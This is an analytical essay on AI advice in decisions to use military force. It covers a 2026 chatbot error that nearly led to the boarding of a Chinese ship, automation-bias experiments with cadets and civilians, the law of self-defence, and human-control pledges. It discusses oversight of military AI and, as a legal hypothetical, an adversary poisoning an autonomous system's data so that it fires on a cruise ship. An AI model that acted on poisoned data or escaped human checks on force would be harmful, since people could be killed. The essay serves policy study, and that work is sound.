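*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write this up in the military's usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary, reliable analysis. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the evidence, discovered the chatbot's error and stopped the operation.

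Much about the AI's part is still unknown, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. The difference may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) notes that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the AI or what led officials to the error. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, or it may have offered them as one possibility and the analyst left out the uncertainty. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, so the whole account rests on anonymous sources.

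The analyst missed the mistake, and so did the commanders, who had the authority to refuse but treated the report as accurate. Supporters of the middle view can fairly say that people caught it in the end, but that happened only when somebody went back to the evidence behind the report. A rule that a person must approve the use of force would not have required this check.

Even a correct report would have left most of the decision open. Carrying weapons components is not an armed attack, and China was not a party to the war. Navies at war have a traditional right to search neutral ships for contraband, which might have made the boarding lawful. But someone still had to judge whether the boarding was worth the risk of a fight with China.

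False intelligence also led to force long before chatbots, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. Her judgement draws on experience, but one incident cannot confirm it. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, but nobody has published a count of them or of similar errors made without AI.

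### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments can provide the counts that incidents do not. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and then gave an answer. In most rounds they next received a suggestion, which the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described some of these advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but the suggestions were right only about half the time, whatever the description.

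People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most prone to automation bias, because they know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. However, these figures measure reliance rather than error, since changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

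*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice by looking carefully at the aircraft.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
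|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as an estimated share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were misled less than half as often as the civilians, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets also had three more years to see chatbots make mistakes.

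Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good advice from a machine, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The figures probably exaggerate how common it was. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice. The study's total is 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the advice matched the answer of a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. It is unclear how often people rejected a useful correction.

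The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Listening more to a tested system is sensible, but here the advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others. The standard format of the report on the Chinese ship had a similar effect, giving readers more confidence than its contents justified.

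Paul Lushenko's 2025 study of what makes people in the US military trust AI in strategic decisions was a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies several features of a system at once to find which ones affect people's choices. Kahn and colleagues, summarising that study and an earlier one of cadets that he conducted with Robert Sparrow, write that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and oversee it. Such surveys measure what officers think they would want from a system. An officer who says she would insist on human oversight may still accept a neatly formatted report without checking it when she is tired.

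Identifying an aircraft is also much easier to check than most advice about war. The cadets could compare the picture with a guide to wings and tails, but a minister who doubts advice about a ship's cargo cannot see into the hold and has to ask someone else. Error rates in a real crisis may therefore be higher than in these experiments, although a minister has advisers and usually more than ten seconds.

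### How advice can become the decision

An official can be alert and sceptical and still have little left to decide, because the software has already filtered what she sees. Suppose a system screens 10,000 cargo manifests and flags five ships. Analysts check those five carefully, but nobody looks at the other 9,995. If the system has wrongly cleared a ship carrying weapons, nobody will correct the mistake. Officials caught the error about the Chinese ship because they were about to act on it, but nobody has a reason to recheck a ship that has been cleared.

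Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Their experiment could not measure it because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. People can also overlook an option because the system did not present it. If a system considers twelve responses to a border incident and presents three, a minister may reject its top recommendation every time and never learn that the other nine included a telephone call that would have ended the dispute.

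Time pressure can also take the decision away from people. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes AI decision support at every stage from campaign planning to strikes. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon's Maven system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to think, but they will be under pressure to act sooner. Stopping also becomes harder once aircraft are flying and a boarding team is ready, because anyone who objects has to justify interrupting a plan that everyone else is carrying out.

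In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about 4 points after human advice. The harder rounds were shorter but also hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. It suggests that pressure makes people rely more on advice from both humans and machines.

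People sometimes defer to a machine for reasons other than haste. According to Kahn and colleagues, early reports that Israeli personnel had only seconds to check targets suggested by the Lavender system were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If an army's procedures require officers to strike whenever a system is 90 per cent confident, an officer who obeys is carrying out a decision her superiors made months earlier, when they chose that threshold, rather than showing automation bias.

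People may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the machine. Analysts learn what odd cargo looks like by reading manifests every day, not by reading summaries. Suppose a system gets 2 per cent of cases wrong and its analysts catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, leaving uncorrected errors in 0.4 per cent of cases. Ten years later the system has improved and gets only 1 per cent wrong, but the analysts are out of practice and catch only 30 per cent of the mistakes. Uncorrected errors have risen to 0.7 per cent of cases.

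These numbers are invented, and an experiment of about twelve minutes cannot show skill fading over years. Two findings make the worry plausible. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Less skilled people can reasonably take more advice, but if a ministry's analysts all become less skilled, they will follow the system more and be less able to notice when they shouldn't.

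A ministry could test its analysts on old manifests once a year with the software switched off. Renic fears that leaders will lose a different ability, moral and political wisdom, which would be even harder to measure.

### When people do better with the machine

Evidence also supports Karina Vold's case for machine help. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. In 2003, by contrast, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Neither a general instruction to trust the machine nor one to distrust it would have been right in both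 years.

Some people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey used advice well. Among those who did badly when practising, and so had reason to doubt themselves, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Knowing something about AI helped them even if they were not experts on aircraft.

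Commanders report larger gains. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, says that faster AI-enabled intelligence work allows missions that would have been impossible years ago. He also says that adversaries' use of AI is undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. An analyst in his command wrote the report on the Chinese ship. A commander's list of successful missions also leaves out warnings his staff never received.

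None of this shows that a person with a machine makes better decisions about war than either would alone. Horowitz and Kahn designed their advisers to be wrong half the time, which is useful for studying bad advice but makes it hard to measure how much good advice helps. A fair test of Vold's proposal would use a system as accurate as the best one available.

### Designing advice that people can refuse

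One remedy is to have people record their own estimate before they see the machine's. The analyst would have had to write down what the manifest showed before opening the chatbot. If that answer was "unclear", the analyst would have had to explain a confident report an hour later. A government could also compare first and final estimates over many cases to learn whether advice was improving them. But people may defend their first answer because they have committed to it.

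In both aircraft experiments, every participant answered before seeing the advice, so the experiments cannot show whether answering first helps. It may be one reason the cadets were seldom misled. Researchers could test this by giving a second group the advice before they answer and comparing the two groups' mistakes.

Showing sources and uncertainty is the remedy that best fits the ship case. A commander who read "a chatbot inferred this from one line of a manifest, and nobody has confirmed it" would probably have asked to see that line before launching aircraft. Each office currently decides whether to include such a sentence. Schuler reports that CNN found US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

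But adding an explanation can backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the designs that best reduced automation bias got users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The cadets' response to the empty "extensive testing" label suggests a similar risk. A confidence figure helps only if somebody has checked that the system is well calibrated.

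A system can also recheck its evidence. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, probably because of outdated data. Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, then changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. That should help with old records but would help less with a recent record that is false, and Keating reports no test of the change.

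A government could instead use competing systems and show officials where they disagree. If two systems each misread 5 per cent of manifests and their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same manifest about once in 400. If half of each system's errors come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous term for a machine part, both will misread the same manifest about once in 40. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may well share such causes. Phoning the port where the ship was loaded is slower but much less likely to repeat the chatbot's mistake.

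Deliberate delay gives people time to make that decision. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, so waiting six hours to confirm what it carries usually does little harm, and a mistaken boarding could do a great deal. But the delay is useful only if someone uses it to look at new evidence. A commander who spends six hours rereading the same report will learn nothing new and may feel more certain.

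Researchers could separate the two effects by giving officials the same false report and varying both how much time they have and whether they can see the original documents. If those with plenty of time but no documents did no better than those in a hurry, a waiting period alone would be a poor safeguard. If access to the documents helped even people in a hurry, governments should prioritize that access in short crises.

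An officer with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning has no time to telephone a port or begin a second analysis. Almost everything the officer would need to disagree with a machine's warning has to be in place beforehand, including a second source of data that does not share the first one's faults, knowledge of the machine's tested error rate, and recent practice at judging warnings without the machine.

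## Who must answer for the decision and give its reasons

Suppose the officer with ten minutes to decide accepts the machine's warning and her government strikes. It turns out that an attack was about to begin and only force would have stopped it, but nobody, including the system's developers, can explain how the machine reached its answer. Some lawyers would see no problem under the rules on when a state may use force, because those rules concern what the state did, not how it decided. Others think a state owes the rest of the world reasons, and that a correct warning doesn't provide them if nobody can explain it.

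### Judging the act and not the decision

The lawyer Katie Johnston defends the first view in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). She argues that even a fully autonomous system that starts a fight makes little difference to the ad bellum rules, because the scale-and-effects test for an armed attack includes no element of fault or intention. A missile that sinks a warship does the same damage whether an admiral or a computer launched it, deliberately or by mistake. Johnston sees AI as a means of reaching the decision, and argues that the ad bellum rules do not concern how or why anyone reached it, unlike the rules on conduct during a war.

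This view protects victims. If a mistaken launch could never be an armed attack, an attacker could take away its victim's right of self-defence by blaming a software fault, and the victim could hardly check that claim while missiles were landing.

The attacker does not escape responsibility either. Lawyers use separate rules of *attribution* to decide whose conduct counts as a state's own, and Johnston expects these general rules to settle many of the questions that AI raises. She thinks it would be wrong for ad bellum lawyers to change their standards first. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) also favours objective standards, arguing that opaque systems make it hard or impossible to reconstruct what anyone intended. It would judge cyber operations by their effects, their causes and what was reasonably foreseeable. But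 judging foreseeability still requires examining part of the government's decision, because what it could have foreseen depends on what it knew and what it tested.

The International Court of Justice has sometimes considered intention. In *Nicaragua* (para. 231), it said it had too little information about the circumstances and "possible motivations" of some cross-border incursions to decide whether they were an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms* (para. 64), it noted that nobody had shown that one mine was laid with the "specific intention" of harming American ships. The judges may only have wanted evidence that someone had aimed force at the state claiming self-defence, which would leave most of Johnston's argument intact. Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban on force in Article 2(4) depends on intention, a question raised in Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on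 the use of force* (2026).

### What a state has to show

A state that claims self-defence still has to persuade others. Roscini writes that it must show its response was necessary and not disproportionate. It must also report to the Security Council.

The duty to report is the least demanding. Article 51 does not specify what the report must contain, so a government could describe the attack and its response truthfully without understanding its own software. However, the Court has used reports as evidence. In *Nicaragua*, at paragraph 200, it said that a missing report may indicate that the state was not itself convinced it was acting in self-defence. This is a problem for a state that counter-attacks automatically, because nobody in its government had formed that conviction when the missiles were launched.

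Necessity is more demanding. At paragraph 73 of *Oil Platforms*, the Court called the requirement "strict and objective" and refused the discretion that the United States had requested for measures taken in good faith. A government therefore can't defend a strike by saying that its best system recommended it. But it doesn't have to explain the system if satellite images and intercepted orders show that an attack was coming and that talks had failed.

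How a state reached its decision can still be evidence about necessity. At paragraph 76 the Court observed that the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about minelaying but apparently never about military activity on the platforms, and that American forces had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". Both facts suggested that the United States had not seen attacking the platforms as necessary. A computer log could be used in the same way. Judges would want an explanation if the log showed that a system ranked a strike ninth out of twelve options on Monday and first on Tuesday, after an official changed one setting.

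Sometimes the machine's output is nearly all the evidence there is. If a system reported a 90 per cent chance of attack based on thousands of weak signals that nobody could list, other governments could judge the figure only by the system's record. Similarly, a customs officer can act on a sniffer dog's alert without knowing what it smelled, because trainers have tested the dog many times. A system that predicts first attacks has no such record, so a state that relied on one would have little to show a court beyond the number.

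Governments have long kept their reasons for using force secret. Deeks and colleagues point out that a state that relies on machine learning may also be unable to explain its decision. They add that a system that could explain its recommendations might help the state account for its decision. Deeks calls the combination of state secrecy and an opaque algorithm a "double black box", the subject of the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). Private suppliers can make decisions even harder to explain if they keep their methods secret from the government. In her brief for Erskine's report, Deeks therefore recommends contracts that let defence departments see a system's data, training process and limitations.

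The table shows what different people would need from a state after a strike.

| Who is asking | What they need | Must someone explain how the machine worked? |
|---|---|---|
| The state that was hit, judging whether it suffered an armed attack | The scale and effects of the force | No |
| The Security Council | A report of the measures taken | No |
| A court judging necessity | Evidence that force was needed, given what the state could have known | Only if the machine's output is the main evidence |
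| A court judging whether a mistake was reasonable | Records of how the state built, tested and protected the system | Yes, in general, though not necessarily for the particular output |
| An official approving the strike, or a parliament reviewing it | Reasons they can check and dispute | Yes, to the extent that the output determined the decision |

A correct output may be enough for a court that has other evidence, but a government that means to use the system again also needs to know how the system reached it. If the system correctly predicted an attack because of a smudge on a satellite image, that success is no reason to trust its next warning. Just war theorists have another reason to ask what led to a decision, because they require right intention. A leader who strikes only because a score has passed 90 may have a just cause but not be acting on it.

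### Three accidents at sea

Explanations matter more when the machine is wrong. Deeks describes three ways a state's automatic defences could start a fight by mistake. In each, State A has a fleet of armed, uncrewed underwater vehicles.

The first system is *flawed*. Its vehicles are meant to stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles at the source of any attack or imminent threat, and State A has put them through its standard tests. Two of State B's warships sail peacefully through State A's waters, as the law allows. The vehicles mistake this for the start of an attack and sink both ships. The training data may have been inadequate, or the developers may have made the system too sensitive, and they may never find out which.

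In the second case, State B has *poisoned* the system by tampering with its data. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship registered in State C and carrying 1,000 passengers for a naval vessel about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre in State C. State B knew that its tampering might cause attacks on harmless targets, but did not necessarily want this.

The third case involves two *competitive* systems, each of which works as its designers intended. State A's vehicles approach State B's just outside State A's territorial sea and use active sonar to study them. State B has trained its vehicles to jam such sonar, and State A has trained its own to treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. State B's vehicles, which are built to fire on anything that shoots in their direction, then sink State A's. Neither state had expected its vehicles to meet another uncrewed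 system.

### How careful a state has to be

Whether State A has broken the law depends on the *standard of care*, the effort a state must make to get the facts right. The UN Charter does not set one. On the strictest reading, a state may use force only if an armed attack has actually occurred, so any mistake is a violation, however careful the state was. But after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it was mistaken about the facts. Several other states, including Britain, France, Germany and Brazil, seemed to agree. The lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake in an on-the-spot defensive reaction.

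Deeks adopts a similar standard for AI, also tentatively, because there is little state practice to go on. The state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. It should use enough good data, test the system in development and in realistic conditions, and make sure it uses only necessary and proportionate force. Because these systems are new and the stakes are high, Deeks would also require three things before deployment: very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an opposing AI system. If states think this is more than a reasonable state would do, she urges them to adopt a higher standard, which she calls "abundance of caution".

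In the flawed case, State A might escape responsibility under the ordinary standard if both its precautions and its error were reasonable. In Deeks's view, State A should have to prove this, and it might have to pay for the damage even if it succeeded. It would be unlikely to meet the higher standard, since thorough testing should have exposed the fault.

In the poisoned case, State A's responsibility depends partly on when State B corrupted the data. If this happened before State A tested the vehicles, State A is probably responsible, because reasonable security would have prevented the tampering and reasonable tests would have revealed it. If it happened later, State A could claim *force majeure*, an excuse for unforeseen events beyond a state's control that make it impossible to comply with the law. Others would answer that anyone who deploys such weapons should expect hackers. The argument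 that State B caused an unlawful use of force against State C is stronger if State B could foresee that missiles would be launched. If it could not, it seems to have intervened unlawfully in State A's affairs, which is a lesser wrong.

Deeks thinks both states acted unreasonably in the competitive case. Jamming is not very threatening, so State A should have had its vehicles try other warnings before firing. State B's response is harder to judge, because underwater shots in international waters may look hostile, but no human life was at risk. Both states should have foreseen that two such systems might meet. Deeks accepts that the encounter might have counted as force majeure in 2015, when such vehicles were rare. Her brief for Erskine's report suggests that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, consider testing how their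 systems interact both as partners and as opponents.

"Very high confidence" is hard to achieve by testing at sea. Suppose State A has 50 vehicles and each meets ten ships a day, for a total of 500 encounters a day. If the system wrongly attacks once in 10,000 encounters, the fleet will attack an innocent ship about every twenty days. Limiting this to one mistake in fifty years requires an error rate of about one in 9 million. By a standard statistical rule, the fleet would need about 27 million test encounters without error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low. At 500 a day, that would take 150 years. Simulations are much faster, but they contain only the situations that somebody thought to include, and neither state in the competitive case had thought of the other's vehicles.

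Johnston's view and Deeks's standard can both be right, because Johnston asks whether the victim has suffered an armed attack, while Deeks asks whether the state that made the mistake broke the law. If State A's error was reasonable, sinking the warships could be an armed attack on State B without being a violation by State A. If a surviving warship fired back, both states would have a claim to have acted lawfully, and neither rule resolves the conflict between those claims.

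It might be easier to prevent the next exchange of fire. Deeks argues that if State C believes State A's account of the poisoning, it should conclude that a forcible response is unnecessary. State A would have to contact State C at once, and might have to share forensic evidence about how the vehicles worked and how State B had corrupted them. That is a lot to ask of a navy, because to prove that its mistake was reasonable, it would have to show the neighbour it had just attacked how its defences work and where they are weak. Some governments would prefer to pay compensation and say nothing. Strict liability would suit them better in that respect, since nobody would need to inspect the tests, but states have not clearly accepted it.

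### Whether anyone may delegate the decision in advance

The rules of state responsibility determine which state must answer to other states, while a country's own constitution determines who may make the decision to use force. A system that starts a war without human approval therefore raises the question of who authorized it. In 2024 Deeks argued that using such a system may amount to delegating the start of a war to a machine. She expects states to be tempted by *hyperwar*, which is fighting too fast for people to direct, such as attacks with hypersonic missiles. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she gives the example of a cyber defence that responds to an attack on a military base by activating hidden software that physically damages the attacker's equipment.

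American presidents have delegated such decisions to other people. Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the armed forces carry out offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. The article *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* warns that lower officials are generally less sensitive to the full range of foreign policy concerns and may not act as the president intended. Congress does not know about every delegation in effect, and sometimes the president does not either.

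The second problem could be worse with a machine. A general who had standing authority to retaliate would know if the two governments had signed a ceasefire the night before. An automatic system would account for the ceasefire only if someone had updated it. But a machine will not exceed its instructions out of anger or ambition, and its log may be a clearer record of what happened than a general's memory. That would only partly help with Deeks's worry that delegation can hide who really made the decision. The log might identify the rule that triggered a strike, but the people who approved the rule may have left office years earlier.

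Another question in the United States is whether Congress may delegate its constitutional power to declare war. In *Delegating War Powers*, Ramsey and Waxman (2024) describe conflicts that presidents began using discretion Congress had given them. They regard the limits of such delegation as the central constitutional question about how the country now goes to war. Under the Supreme Court's modern doctrine, Congress can generally delegate a power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for using it. Beach takes a stricter view in *Authorization and Delegation*, arguing from historical practice that Congress cannot delegate the decision on when the country may use offensive force against another sovereign state.

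A law that let a system return fire during an attack would be easier to defend on either view than one that let it strike first. Most American lawyers accept that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. Grimal and Pollard's machine would authorise action against a threat years away, and so would exercise the kind of offensive discretion that Beach thinks Congress must keep.

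The "intelligible principle" test does not suit machines well. If Congress authorised automatic retaliation "when the system detects an armed attack", the principle would be intelligible, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an armed attack and how probable one must be before the system retaliates. An engineer who set that threshold at 90 per cent would be making a choice about war that no legislator had voted on. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that lawyers neglect such choices because they look only at how wars start and how states fight them. In peacetime, developers build policy aims, legal interpretations and value judgements into military software, and these can shape what happens later. A legislature could require the government to submit the threshold for approval, in secret if necessary, and again whenever it changed.

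Deeks urges Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight, and advises every state to check its own rules before it introduces such systems. In Erskine's report, Deeks also recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions on whether and when the armed forces may delegate force to autonomous systems. After an error, the state should openly review what happened, perhaps using the reviews that follow civilian casualties as a model. Germany's rules on military missions abroad make an exception for urgency. Parliament must normally approve an armed mission in advance, but in an emergency the government can act first and seek approval afterwards. If parliament refuses, the government must end the mission. This works for a deployment of troops because they can be withdrawn, whereas parliament can't call back a missile after launch.

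### What states have promised about human control

Most international agreements on military AI concern weapons used during a war. For example, the political declaration on military AI that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 focuses on weapons systems and refers states to the law on conduct during war. According to Erskine and Miller, the agreements focus on weapons partly because AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war does not look like part of the "kill chain", and partly because governments discuss such decisions in secret and dislike limits on how they make them.

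Nuclear weapons are the exception. At a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States pledged to maintain human control over decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control such decisions. Neither commitment would stop a state from automating a conventional missile strike or a cyber attack that started a war.

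The wording also determines whether a pledge covers machine advice. The three governments' 2022 pledge covers actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as to carrying it out. So does the "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported in September 2024, after a summit on military AI in Seoul. A model that summarises early-warning data for a president surely informs her decision. Biden and Xi's understanding covers only the decision itself. Benjamin Zala, a contributor to Erskine's report, wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early warning as well as in launch orders, and to include the systems of allies without nuclear weapons.

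The UN General Assembly addressed military AI beyond nuclear and autonomous weapons in resolution 79/239 of December 2024. It affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. Erskine and Miller report that it also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on how military AI affects peace and security, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. That request is broad enough to include decision support, and the UN's disarmament office has published recommendations from the Australian National University on the resort to force. But neither the affirmation nor the request obliges any state to keep a person in control.

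President Trump and President Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that this agreement was not in any of the written statements released after the talks. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

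| Commitment | Nuclear weapons only? | Does it cover machine advice? |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the US, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if the advice is critical to informing the decision |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No, only the decision to use the weapons |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | The clause on human control is | Yes, within that clause |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | No | Yes, but it does not require human control |
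| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | No | Apparently, but no text says how |

If Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement in Shenzhen is the only one of these that would require a human role in a conventional decision to go to war. It is also the hardest to hold either government to, because they could later disagree about what they had promised. The word "involved" is also weak, since people were involved at every stage of the mistake about the Chinese ship.

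Formal promises have also not stopped people from relying more on machines. Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports an October 2026 warning from Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, that AI was increasingly taking over from human judgement in military affairs, including in the nuclear domain. It also reports that in September the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" through which it and China would warn each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The mechanism would not limit which decisions either country may leave to machines, but a state whose underwater vehicles had just sunk two warships by mistake could use it to say so before the other side fired back.
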